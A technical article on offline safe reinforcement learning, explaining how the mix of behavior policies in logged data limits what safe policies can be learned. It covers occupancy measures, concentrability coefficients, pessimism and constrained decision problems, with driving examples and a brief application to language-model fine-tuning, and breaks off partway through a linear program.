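# How the Mix of Behavior Policies in Logged Data Limits Learnable Safe Behavior

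## Logged data, behavior policies and safety targets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, on a fixed log of past behavior. The policy doesn't try out any actions while it learns. For example, suppose a developer has recordings of two groups of drivers. The cautious ones keep a long gap to the car in front and brake early, while the reckless ones follow closely and sometimes hit things. The developer wants a policy that gets passengers to their destination at an acceptable level of risk, and must train it using only these recordings.

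A learner can tell from the cautious recordings how to keep a long gap, but not what happens at a short one. The recordings also show few recoveries from trouble, because cautious drivers seldom get into it. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for autonomous cars, notes that demonstrations without mistakes contain no corrections. It describes a remedy in which deliberately worse drivers visit the missing situations and an expert labels each one with the right action. Reckless recordings supply some of the missing evidence about consequences, but a learner that simply copies them will drive recklessly. If neither group drove on ice, no combination of the recordings will show how the car handles there.

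Real traffic data contain such groups. *HAD-Gen* (2025) recovered cautious, normal and aggressive driving policies from recordings of human drivers, and the aggressive policy kept less distance from other cars. Some developers respond by filtering their data. According to a biography of Elon Musk quoted by Greenspun (2023), Tesla trained its driving network only on clips in which human labelers judged that the driver had handled the situation well. This filtering removes the bad drivers' influence, but it also removes the evidence of what bad driving leads to.

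Each driver in these examples is a behavior policy, which is a rule, person or model whose actions produced part of the log. The behavior mix is the set of policies that produced a log, together with the share of the data each one produced.

Developers accept the limits of a fixed log because ordinary reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, is often too dangerous or expensive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a robot cannot crash thousands of times and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments on patients. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway where a half-trained navigation system cannot experiment but can learn from historical data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a sales chatbot as an example where the obstacle is expense. The chatbot would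 need a great many live conversations to learn by trial and error, but a business can record the ones its human staff are already having.

Training offline poses no risk in itself, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, since the learner never touches the real environment. The risk arrives at deployment. By then the policy depends on whatever situations the behavior policies happened to visit, and Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that an offline learner cannot improve this inherited coverage. (Theorists measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between a policy's visit frequency and the log's.)

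### The constrained decision problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a state $s$, which for a car includes its speed, its position and the traffic around it. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each available action $a$, such as braking or changing lanes. The action earns a reward $r$, for instance for progress along the route, and may incur a cost $c \geq 0$, a logged signal of harm or rule violation. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The sequence from the start of an episode to its end is a trajectory $\tau$, with total reward $R(\tau)$ and total cost $C(\tau)$.

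Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, state the learner's task in its standard form. Among all policies whose expected total cost is at most a limit $\kappa$, the learner must find the one with the highest expected total reward. In symbols, it maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ while keeping $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$, where both averages are over the trajectories that the policy produces.

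Reward and cost stay separate, so faster trips cannot make up for exceeding the limit. In the offline version, the learner must solve this problem using a log that pools datasets from several behavior policies.

### A log as a weighted average

To connect a log with the policies behind it, theorists use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. For episodes of fixed length $T$, it is

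$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

These frequencies sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. (Many papers, including *OASIS*, use a version that gives later steps less weight.) A policy's expected cost is $T$ times the average of $c(s,a)$ under $d^{\pi}$. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses this to treat constrained problems as linear programs, because both the objective and the constraint are linear in the occupancy measure.

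The same linearity gives a simple description of a mixed log. If behavior policy $\pi_i$ produced a share $w_i$ of the episodes, then with enough data the log's distribution is

$$d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, d^{\pi_i}(s,a),$$

and the average cost per logged episode is the same weighted average of the behavior policies' expected costs.

Behavior cloning trains a policy to imitate the logged actions by supervised learning: the input is the state, and the target is the action that somebody took there. It has a long history in driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces it to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. A perfect clone of a mixed log chooses each action as often as the log shows it in that state:

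$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d^{\pi_i}(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i w_i\, d^{\pi_i}(s)},$$

where $d^{\pi_i}(s)$ is the frequency with which $\pi_i$ visits state $s$. The weights therefore change from state to state. Two meters behind a truck at highway speed, where only reckless drivers ever find themselves, the clone does what reckless drivers do, however small their share of the log.

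Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that a cloned policy that depends only on the current state reproduces the occupancy measure of the whole log, even when many different policies produced it. (With fixed-length episodes, the state must include the time step.) The clone therefore matches the log's average reward and, since costs add up just as rewards do, its average cost.

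In a toy example with invented numbers, a trip consists of 100 moments behind another car. At each moment the driver either keeps a distance, which has a cost of 0, or tailgates, which has a cost of 1. Cautious drivers tailgate at 2% of moments and reckless drivers at 30%, independently from one moment to the next, so their expected costs per trip are 2 and 30. Cautious drivers made 70% of the trips, so the log and the clone both have an average cost of $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 30 = 10.4$. The clone exceeds a cost limit of 5, although most of the data came from drivers who comply with it.

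The average is all that carries over. Laroche and colleagues warn that two policies with the same occupancy measure can still produce quite different trajectories, and the toy example shows how much this can matter for safety. In the log, about 69% of trips cost 5 or less, nearly all of them by cautious drivers. The clone has no fixed character. It tailgates at 10.4% of moments on every trip, and only about 4% of its trips stay within 5. (A clone that also sees the history of the trip could work out which kind of driver it is imitating, which would narrow the gap.)

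Real clones can do worse than the average, because they make errors. Levine and colleagues present the classic result that if a clone errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ on the states in its training data, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. One mistake can take the clone into states that no demonstrator visited, where it keeps making mistakes. With correct labels for the states that the clone itself reaches, the bound grows only as $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the first bound is about 100 mistakes, the most possible in 100 steps, and the second is about one. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, accordingly treats a low error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

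A learner that uses the logged rewards and costs doesn't have to reproduce the average behavior in the log. In the toy example, keeping a distance has a logged cost of zero, so a learner can choose it at every moment and be safer than any driver in the data. This works because the example has only one situation and the log contains both actions. In more complex problems, improving on the log means answering what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions about courses of action that nobody in the log followed, and the answers are only as good as the logged evidence about similar courses of action.

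The behavior mix still matters a great deal to such learners. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained the same offline method on simulator logs from different behavior policies. Most of these policies were versions of one imitation-trained driver, with different amounts of random noise added to its planned path. In scenes with a sudden hazard, the policy trained on the low-noise log collided 45.0% of the time, and the one trained on the high-noise log collided 69.4% of the time. Combining the two logs lowered the collision rate to 28.1%, which is below the rate for either log alone and far from their average. Combining the low-noise log with fully random driving raised it to 74.7%. The hazard suite has only 20 scenes, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the spread between them, which is wide.

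### Three kinds of safety target

"Safe" can mean several things in this literature, and the differences affect what a log has to contain. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations. Three targets matter most here:

- **A limit on expected cost:** $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$. Individual episodes may exceed the limit if others make up for it.
- **A limit that every episode must meet:** $\Pr(C(\tau) \le \kappa) = 1$.
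- **Zero violations:** no episode ever incurs any cost. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as $C(\pi) = 0$, where $C(\pi)$ is the expected cost. Because costs are never negative, an average of zero leaves no room for a costly episode.

For the same $\kappa$, a policy that meets the limit in every episode also meets it on average, but a policy that meets it on average may exceed it in some episodes. In the toy driver example with $\kappa = 5$, the cautious driver has an expected cost of 2, and a policy that drives recklessly on one trip in ten and cautiously on the rest has an expected cost of 4.8. Both meet the limit on average, but neither meets it in every episode, since even the cautious driver exceeds 5 on about 1.5% of trips. Definitions in the literature can hide this difference. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) calls a trajectory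 unsafe when its total cost exceeds the budget, and a policy safe when its expected cost is within the budget. By those definitions, the cautious driver is a safe policy that sometimes produces unsafe trajectories.

A limit on expected cost requires the least from the data. The learner needs good estimates of average costs in the states its policy will visit, and a rare bad outcome affects those averages only in proportion to its frequency.

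Meeting a limit in every episode also requires evidence about the worst outcomes. Wachi and colleagues show that a policy can meet such a limit by tracking its remaining budget and never taking an action whose cost exceeds it. Ignoring discounting, the budget starts at $\kappa$ and shrinks with each cost. A driver who has used most of the budget early in the trip needs a way to finish from the car's current position at almost no further cost. The log has to contain such a way to finish, and a low average cost for the rest of the trip is not enough.

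A target of zero violations can be met only if some way of acting from the first state onward never breaks a rule. The target is also hard to verify from a finite log. A policy that breaks a rule in 0.3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a violation, so a clean record of that length cannot establish that the true rate is zero unless the learner knows something about how the system works. Clean logs also lack examples of what counts as a violation. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by giving the learner a description of the constraint along with the log.

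A strict enough limit on the average number of violations also limits the probability of any violation. The chance that an episode contains a violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, so holding the expected number to 0.01 keeps at least 99% of episodes free of violations. A policy that satisfies the probability limit may still fail the stricter limit on the average, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses about its own version of the result. Wachi and colleagues observe that guarantees for every episode usually bring more safety but lower performance, and that most offline work up to 2024 targeted expected cost.

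### Language models in the same frame

Fine-tuning language models fits this framework with one large simplification. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the prompt as the state, the model's complete response as the action, and one prompt with its response as an entire episode. The response does not determine the next prompt, so errors cannot build up over a chain of states, though they can in conversations with several turns. The cost might be 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

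The behavior policies are the people and earlier models that wrote the logged responses. The same textbook gives two examples. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, began with about 10,000 training examples, mainly written by people. The open model Tülu 3 began with about a million, mostly synthetic examples from models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

With single-step episodes, the weights in the average are each model's share of the logged answers to a given prompt. If a careful model wrote 95% of those answers and a lax model wrote 5%, a perfect clone answers like the lax model 5% of the time. If only the lax model answered the prompt, the clone always answers like the lax model.

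Fine-tuning on such a log is offline learning. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes offline from online methods by how developers collect the feedback. Offline methods use a fixed log of responses from a reference policy, while online methods collect responses from a policy that is updated every round. The log often consists of preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with a label for the better or safer one. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that these responses come from an existing distribution, not from the ideal model that training aims for, so guarantees for language models need an assumption about coverage, as they do for cars.

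## Coverage: which policies a log holds evidence about

A log supports a state-action pair if the behavior policies visit that pair with nonzero probability, and it supports a policy if it supports every pair that the policy visits. Support is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how much evidence the log contains. Suppose drivers overtake on a blind bend in one of every million moments. Their log supports overtaking there, but a sample of 10,000 moments has only about a 1% chance of containing any examples of it.

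Coverage is a matter of degree. In the notation for occupancy measures, the concentrability coefficient is

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)} .$$

The subscript distinguishes the coefficient from $C(\tau)$, the total cost of a trajectory. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as zero and any positive number divided by zero as infinity. Pairs that the policy never visits therefore don't affect the coefficient, but a single visited pair with no support in the data makes it infinite. The coefficient is never below 1, because both distributions sum to 1.

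In the toy example of cautious and reckless drivers, tailgating occurs in 10.4% of the moments in the pooled log. A policy that never tailgates has a coefficient of 1/0.896, or about 1.1, and one that always tailgates has a coefficient of 1/0.104, or about 9.6. Without the reckless drivers, tailgating would make up 2% of the log, and the coefficient for always tailgating would rise to 50. Both logs contain evidence about both policies, but a learner needs far more records from the cautious drivers' log than from the pooled log to evaluate the policy that always tailgates.

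### Why the error grows as the square root of C/n

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average cost per step of a policy that nobody in the log followed. The log contains $n$ independent records with costs between 0 and 1, but it contains the situations in the wrong proportions. The developer can correct this by giving each record the weight $\rho(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ and averaging the weighted costs. The size of the error follows in four steps:

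1. The weighted average is correct in expectation. Multiplying by $\rho$ cancels the log's frequencies and puts the policy's in their place, so $\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{D}}}[\rho\, c] = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[c]$.
2. Since costs are at most 1, the variance of one weighted record is at most $\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{D}}}[\rho^2]$.
3. One factor of $\rho$ again swaps the log's frequencies for the policy's, so $\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{D}}}[\rho^2] = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\rho]$, which is at most $C_\pi$.
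4. Averaging $n$ records divides the variance by $n$, so the typical error is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$.

A coefficient of 9.6 therefore means that 10,000 records give the same guarantee as about 1,000 records from the policy itself. Step 3 also shows that the maximum ratio can be too pessimistic, since the error depends on the average ratio along the policy's own path. For example, if a policy spends 1% of its time at a pair with a ratio of 100 and the rest at pairs with a ratio of about 1, its coefficient is 100 but its average ratio is about 2.

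This estimator is hard to use because its weights require $d^{\pi}$, which depends on how the environment responds to a policy that nobody has run. A developer who knows the behavior policies can instead weight whole trajectories by multiplying the ratios of action probabilities at each step. Those weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon. Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability for 100 steps, and the state never changes. A policy that always takes the same action has a coefficient of 2, but its trajectory weight can reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

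Learners avoid it by estimating a value function $f(s,a)$, which predicts the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. A correct prediction equals the immediate cost plus the average prediction at the next step. The amount by which $f$ violates this equation is its Bellman error, $b(s,a)$. When the errors are added up along a trajectory, each prediction cancels against the next one, so the error in the estimated cost per episode is exactly $T$ times the average Bellman error on the policy's own path. In the notation for episodes of $T$ steps, with the time step as part of the state, the argument that Jiang and Xie give becomes

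$$|\hat{J}-J| = T\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[b]\bigr| \;\le\; T\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[b^2]} \;\le\; T\sqrt{C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{D}}}[b^2]} \;\lesssim\; T\,V\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log|\mathcal{F}|}{n}} .$$

Here $J$ is the true expected cost, $\hat{J}$ is the estimate, $V$ is the largest possible total cost and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate value functions. The first inequality holds because an average never exceeds the square root of the average of the squares. The second holds because $d^{\pi}$ is at most $C_\pi$ times $d^{\mathcal{D}}$ at every pair, and squared errors are never negative. The last comes from fitting $f$ to $n$ records and needs an important extra assumption about the candidates.

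All of this also requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next. If the records omit how wet the road was, for example, the learner may have to use the whole history as the state. Jiang and Xie point out that the coefficient then becomes a ratio of history probabilities, and the exponential growth returns.

### Covering every policy, or only a good one

Evaluating one given policy is easier than finding the best among many. A simple learner estimates the value of every candidate policy and picks the policy with the highest estimate. It needs all of the estimates to be accurate, because it can pick a bad policy whose value it overestimates by chance. Early guarantees therefore assumed all-policy coverage, meaning a small value of $\max_\pi C_\pi$.

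Logs often cannot meet that requirement. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which each sequence of choices leads to its own endpoint. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million endpoints. At least one endpoint must receive about a millionth or less of the log's final steps, so the coefficient is at least about a million for a policy that always ends there.

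Without all-policy coverage, it is easy to construct a case where the simple learner fails. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a single decision in which the best action always earns 1/2 and the others earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log contains one try of a bad action, which happened to earn 1, the simple learner ranks it above the best action, however many times the best action appears. The paper also proves that for any log size of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action makes up more than 90% of the log in expectation, yet the simple learner loses an amount that doesn't shrink as the log grows and can be nearly 0.3. Similarly, an action that causes harm 10% of the time has an 81% chance of looking harmless after two tries.

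Pessimism removes this problem by scoring each action with a cautious estimate that gets worse as data get scarcer. For rewards, the learner subtracts a penalty from the average, and for costs it adds one. The version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyzed for a single decision subtracts

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $N(a)$ is how often action $a$ appears in the log, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that the penalty is too small somewhere. For example, suppose one action has an average reward of 0.50 over 900 tries and another has 0.75 over four tries. With $\delta = 0.05$ the penalties are 0.05 and 0.74, so the scores are 0.45 and 0.01, and the learner chooses the well-tested action.

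A short argument shows why only one policy needs coverage. Let $L(a)$ be the cautious score, and assume it is below the true reward $r(a)$ for every action. The learner picks the action $\hat{a}$ with the highest score. For any other action $a'$,

$$r(a') - r(\hat{a}) \;\le\; r(a') - L(\hat{a}) \;\le\; r(a') - L(a') \;\le\; 2\,b(a') .$$

The uncertainty about every action except $a'$, including $\hat{a}$, has dropped out. If $a'$ has coefficient $C$, it appears in about $n/C$ records, so the loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$. Since $a'$ doesn't have to be the best action, the learner does nearly as well as any action that the log covers. Theorists call this a guarantee under single-policy coverage.

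Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this reasoning to problems with many steps. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts a penalty and keeps the highest result. The loss relative to the optimal policy is then at most twice the sum of the penalties that the optimal policy would incur along its path. They identify two main sources of loss. The first is the danger of lucky records, which they call "spurious correlation" and which pessimism eliminates. The second is scarce data about the optimal policy, which causes "intrinsic uncertainty" that they proved no algorithm can eliminate.

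The guarantee holds for any log, though it is weak when coverage is poor. The people who collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even changing their methods as they went, as long as rewards and next states depended only on the current state and action. A learner can therefore use a mixed log without knowing which behavior policy produced which record. The condition fails if drivers reacted to something that also affected the outcome and is missing from the log, such as a pedestrian outside the camera's view.

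### What no algorithm can learn from missing data

The simplest lower bound comes from comparing two worlds that differ only where the log has no data. Suppose a familiar route has a value of 1/2, and an exit that no logged driver took has a value of 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both worlds produce the same logs, so a learner that takes the exit with probability $p$ in one must do so in the other. Its expected loss is $(1-p)/2$ if the exit is good and $p/2$ if the exit is bad. These add up to 1/2, so the learner loses at least 1/4 in at least one world, no matter how large the log is. A pessimistic learner sets $p = 0$, so it misses the good exit but matches the best covered policy in both worlds. More generally, according to Steier, an infinite coefficient makes consistent policy improvement impossible without further assumptions.

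A similar argument works when data are scarce rather than absent. Suppose one record in every $C$ shows the exit, whose value is either $1/2 + \varepsilon$ or $1/2 - \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. Telling the two cases apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of the exit, or about $C/\varepsilon^2$ records in total. With $n$ records, the learner therefore cannot detect differences much smaller than $\sqrt{C/n}$. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, for a single decision and coefficients of at least 2, every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least this order, so no algorithm can improve on pessimism's worst-case loss there by more than a logarithmic factor.

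For problems with $S$ states and episodes of $T$ steps, their lower bound corresponds to a loss of order $\sqrt{T^3 S C/n}$, where $n$ now counts episodes. Their algorithm guaranteed a loss of order $\sqrt{T^5 S C/n}$. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gave an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

For a single decision, a coefficient below 2 means that the best action makes up more than half of the log in expectation. A learner that picks the most common action then has an expected loss that shrinks exponentially with $n$, much faster than with pessimism. Above 2, the same rule can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of their penalty is best both below and above 2. But when there are at least two situations with one decision in each, they proved that pessimism is nearly optimal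 at every level of coverage, and that with purely expert data it matches the accuracy of behavior cloning. They conjectured that the same holds for problems with many steps.

### What mixing behavior policies does to coverage

Mixing can dilute the evidence about a policy, but only by a limited amount. Suppose behavior policy $\pi_i$ produced a share $w_i$ of the log, and let $C_i$ be the coefficient that some target policy $\pi$ would have if $\pi_i$ had produced the whole log. Since the log's distribution is a weighted average, it is at least $w_i d^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ at every pair. Therefore

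$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)} \;\le\; \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{w_i\, d^{\pi_i}(s,a)} \;\le\; \frac{C_i}{w_i},$$

and $C_\pi \le C_i/w_i$ for every $i$. The smallest of these bounds is the one that matters. If the target is one of the behavior policies itself, then $C_i = 1$ and its coefficient is at most $1/w_i$. In the toy example, reckless drivers made 30% of the trips, so the bound for their policy is 3.3. The actual coefficient is 2.9, because the cautious drivers also tailgate occasionally.

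The total number of records cancels out of the resulting guarantee. Policy $\pi_i$ contributed $n_i = w_i n$ records, so an error of order $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$ is at most of order $\sqrt{C_i/n_i}$. If careful drivers produced 1% of a million records, this bound is the same as for a log with only their 10,000 records, so adding other drivers' data cannot weaken it. A pessimistic learner's guarantee therefore depends on the number of good records, while a clone's performance depends on their share because it reproduces the log's average behavior.

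This bound describes the evidence in the log, but an algorithm may still use that evidence badly. In Noguchi and Yamamoto's driving experiment, adding random driving to a log made the trained policy collide more often.

A mix can also cover a policy that none of its members covers alone. Consider two drivers who each merge onto a highway and then follow another car:

| | Merge | Follow | Cost per trip |
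|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | gently (cost 0) | tailgates (cost 1) | 1 |
| Driver B | sharply (cost 1) | keeps a distance (cost 0) | 1 |
| Target policy | gently (cost 0) | keeps a distance (cost 0) | 0 |

We assume that both ways of merging lead to the same position in the lane. Driver A's log contains no example of keeping a distance, and driver B's contains no gentle merge, so the target's coefficient is infinite for either log alone. In an equal mix, each of the four state-action pairs makes up a quarter of the records. The target spends half of its steps at each of two pairs, so its coefficient is $(1/2)/(1/4) = 2$. If driver A produced 90% of the log, the coefficient would be 10. Both mixes contain enough to learn a trip with no cost, although every logged trip has a cost of 1. The bound $C_i/w_i$ is infinite for both drivers, so it does not show that the mixed log covers the target.

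The example depends on both kinds of merge leaving the car in the same position in the lane. If gentle merges left the car behind a truck and sharp ones left it in open road, driver B's records would contain no examples of keeping a distance behind a truck, and the coefficient would be infinite again. Joining parts of different trajectories requires behavior policies that reach the same states and then take different actions.

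Logs don't have to be in one place to provide coverage together. Woo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied several data holders who cannot share their logs, each with a different behavior policy. The holders train separately and periodically combine their value estimates, with a penalty for state-action pairs that are rare across all the logs. The number of records each holder needs falls in proportion to the number of holders and depends on coverage by the average of their distributions, so no single holder has to cover the optimal policy. Keeping the logs separate requires more records than a similar algorithm needs on pooled data, by roughly a factor of the episode length.

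### When good coverage isn't enough

The guarantees with a factor of $S$ are useless for camera images or text, where almost every state is new. Learners in such problems choose a value function from a limited set of candidates, such as those that a particular neural network can represent. In ordinary supervised learning, it is enough for the set to contain the right answer, a condition called realizability. Offline learning usually also needs Bellman completeness, which means that if we add the immediate reward at each state-action pair to any candidate's average value at the next step, the resulting function is also in the set. The last step of the error bound for value functions relied on this extra assumption.

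Completeness is an awkward requirement because adding candidates to the set can break it. Jiang and Xie recount that without it, a standard method that repeatedly refits the value function can diverge even with infinite data, one adjustable parameter and the correct value function in the set. This shows only that one method fails, and for years it was unclear whether a better algorithm could succeed with coverage and realizability alone.

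*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that, on some problems, any algorithm needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With a billion states, this is about a thousand records, up to a constant factor. The result holds even though these problems have only two actions and two candidate value functions, the candidates include the correct value function of every policy, and every policy has a coefficient of at most 16.

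The cause is what they call over-coverage. The log contains states that no policy can reach, and spurious correlations between these states and the reachable ones leave the learner uncertain about how the environment works. Real behavior policies cannot produce records of unreachable states, so the second theorem uses a log from a mixture of policies, with many records of states that are common at some time steps and rare or unreachable at others. The number of records must then grow with the number of states, or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective length of an episode. Extra variety in a behavior mix can therefore confuse a learner that relies on a limited set of value functions, even though it cannot weaken the bound $C_i/w_i$.

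Adding completeness doesn't always help when the log covers only the optimal policy. Some popular methods, including conservative Q-learning, estimate only the optimal value function $Q^*$, which gives the best achievable future reward after each action. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved that realizability of $Q^*$, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are not sufficient together.

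The counterexample starts with two actions whose immediate rewards differ by a small amount $\Delta$. Each action leads through one of a huge number of intermediate states to a junction, the better action to B and the other to A. The behavior policy always took the same action at both junctions, which earns 1 at B and 0 at A. Junction A also has two untried actions, one earning 1 and the other $-2$. The optimal policy goes to B and takes the logged action, so the log covers it well, with a coefficient of at most 2.

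The learner still struggles to find it. Because a good but untried action exists at A, the best achievable value is 1 at both junctions, so knowing $Q^*$ doesn't help the learner tell which junction each intermediate state leads to. The learner can compare the small immediate rewards, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records, or wait until the same intermediate state appears in two kinds of record, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$. The records in this version are single steps because full trajectories would reveal where each first action leads, but a longer version of the problem remains hard even with full trajectories. A wrong guess sends the learner to a junction where the only tested action earns nothing, whereas in most problems confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ loses only $\Delta$.

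Liu and colleagues conclude from this that offline learning involves two separate difficulties: estimating values, and choosing a policy that is acceptable under all the value functions that remain plausible. They illustrate the second with three actions. Under one plausible value function, the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. Under the other, these values are swapped. The third action is worth slightly less than 1 under both. A learner using a common form of pessimism picks the value function with the lowest optimal value and acts as if it were true, so it chooses one of the first two actions and risks getting 0. A learner that compares the actions under both functions chooses the third, which is worth almost as much as the best action under either.

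They also found conditions that make this choice manageable: a clear gap between the best action and the next best, a suitably curved set of options when actions are continuous, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Assuming such a penalty and completeness, they gave the first guarantee for conservative Q-learning on problems too large for a table of values. These results are upper bounds that rely on added assumptions, so they don't conflict with the counterexample.

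### Can neural networks generalize beyond the log?

The ratio of raw frequencies can be far too strict a measure of coverage, because neural networks generalize. A network that has seen thousands of trucks can recognize a new one, even though that exact image has zero probability in the log and the coefficient is therefore infinite. Any replacement for the ratio depends on an assumption about how seen and unseen cases are related.

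Linear structure is the clearest case. Suppose a cost is exactly a constant plus a multiple of speed, and the log contains equal numbers of records at 30 and 60 km/h. The ratio for driving at 90 km/h is infinite, but the learner can extrapolate because two points determine a line. The feature-based coefficient that Jiang and Xie describe measures coverage by the directions in which the features vary instead of by raw frequencies. It equals 10 for 90 km/h, so the error there is larger than at the logged speeds but still shrinks as data accumulate.

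Now suppose the quantity is braking distance, which grows roughly with the square of speed. A straight line through the correct values at 30 and 60 underestimates the distance at 90 by 22%, and more records at 30 and 60 will not correct it. A pessimistic penalty based on the linear model doesn't help either, because it shrinks with more data while the error stays the same. As in the argument about two worlds, the line and the curve fit the records at those two speeds equally well. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the physics or a test at another speed.

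When a problem has several steps, the structure must also cover how the environment changes. The standard assumption is that both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and Jin and colleagues proved that pessimism is nearly optimal under this assumption. A much weaker assumption is that only the optimal value function is linear. Foster and colleagues cite a two-state example of this weaker case in which the log covers every feature direction, but the learner still cannot identify the optimal policy even with infinite data.

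Deep networks learn their own features, and there is little theoretical assurance that these have the required structure. One common heuristic treats the network's last layer as a fixed set of linear features and computes the penalty from it, but Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the guarantee. Another keeps the learned policy's action probabilities close to those of the behavior policy. This limits the ratio between the two probabilities at each step, but the ratios multiply over a trajectory. If the learned policy can make each action at most 1.1 times as likely as the behavior policy does, it can still make a particular sequence of 100 actions almost 14,000 times as likely.

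## Learning under a safety constraint from partial data

Guarantees for pessimistic learners compare policies with one another. Under a safety constraint, a policy's cost must also stay within a fixed limit, so the learner is sensitive to errors that would not matter if it only had to compare policies.

Suppose a developer has a cost limit of 5 and three driving policies with expected costs of 3, 4.5 and 6, where the riskier policies earn more reward. If every reward estimate is too high by 1, the ranking stays the same, so the error doesn't affect which policy the developer chooses. If every cost estimate is too low by 1, the third policy appears to have a cost of 5, so the developer chooses it and violates the limit. If every cost estimate is too high by 1, the second policy appears to have a cost of 5.5, so the developer chooses the first and gives up reward even though the second is within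 the limit.

Such errors matter because the best permitted policy usually lies right at the cost limit $\kappa$. When extra risk earns extra reward, a learner that maximizes reward will take as much risk as the limit allows. Even an estimate that is correct on average is too low about half the time, so a policy with an estimated cost of exactly $\kappa$ has roughly an even chance of exceeding $\kappa$. Searching for high reward increases that chance because it favors policies whose costs are underestimated.

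A learner can stay within the cost limit $\kappa$ by estimating costs pessimistically. Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward and cost. Suppose the learner has a cost estimate $U(\pi)$ that is never below $J_c(\pi)$ and exceeds it by at most $2b(\pi)$, where $b(\pi)$ is small for well-covered policies. If the learner accepts only policies with $U(\pi) \le \kappa$, it meets the limit. By the same argument as for rewards alone, it also earns nearly as much reward as any well-covered policy $\pi'$ with $J_c(\pi') + 2b(\pi') \le \kappa$.

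In principle, then, the log only has to cover one good policy whose cost is somewhat below the limit. But there are far too many policies to score one by one, and the faster methods researchers have developed often need more from the data.

### The linear program and the lowest supported cost

One way to search without listing policies is to treat the occupancy measure as the unknown. Let $d(s,a)$ be a candidate occupancy measure, with the time step included in the state. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to $s'$, which is zero after the last step. The constrained problem becomes a linear program:

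$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{d \ge 0}\quad & T\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)\\
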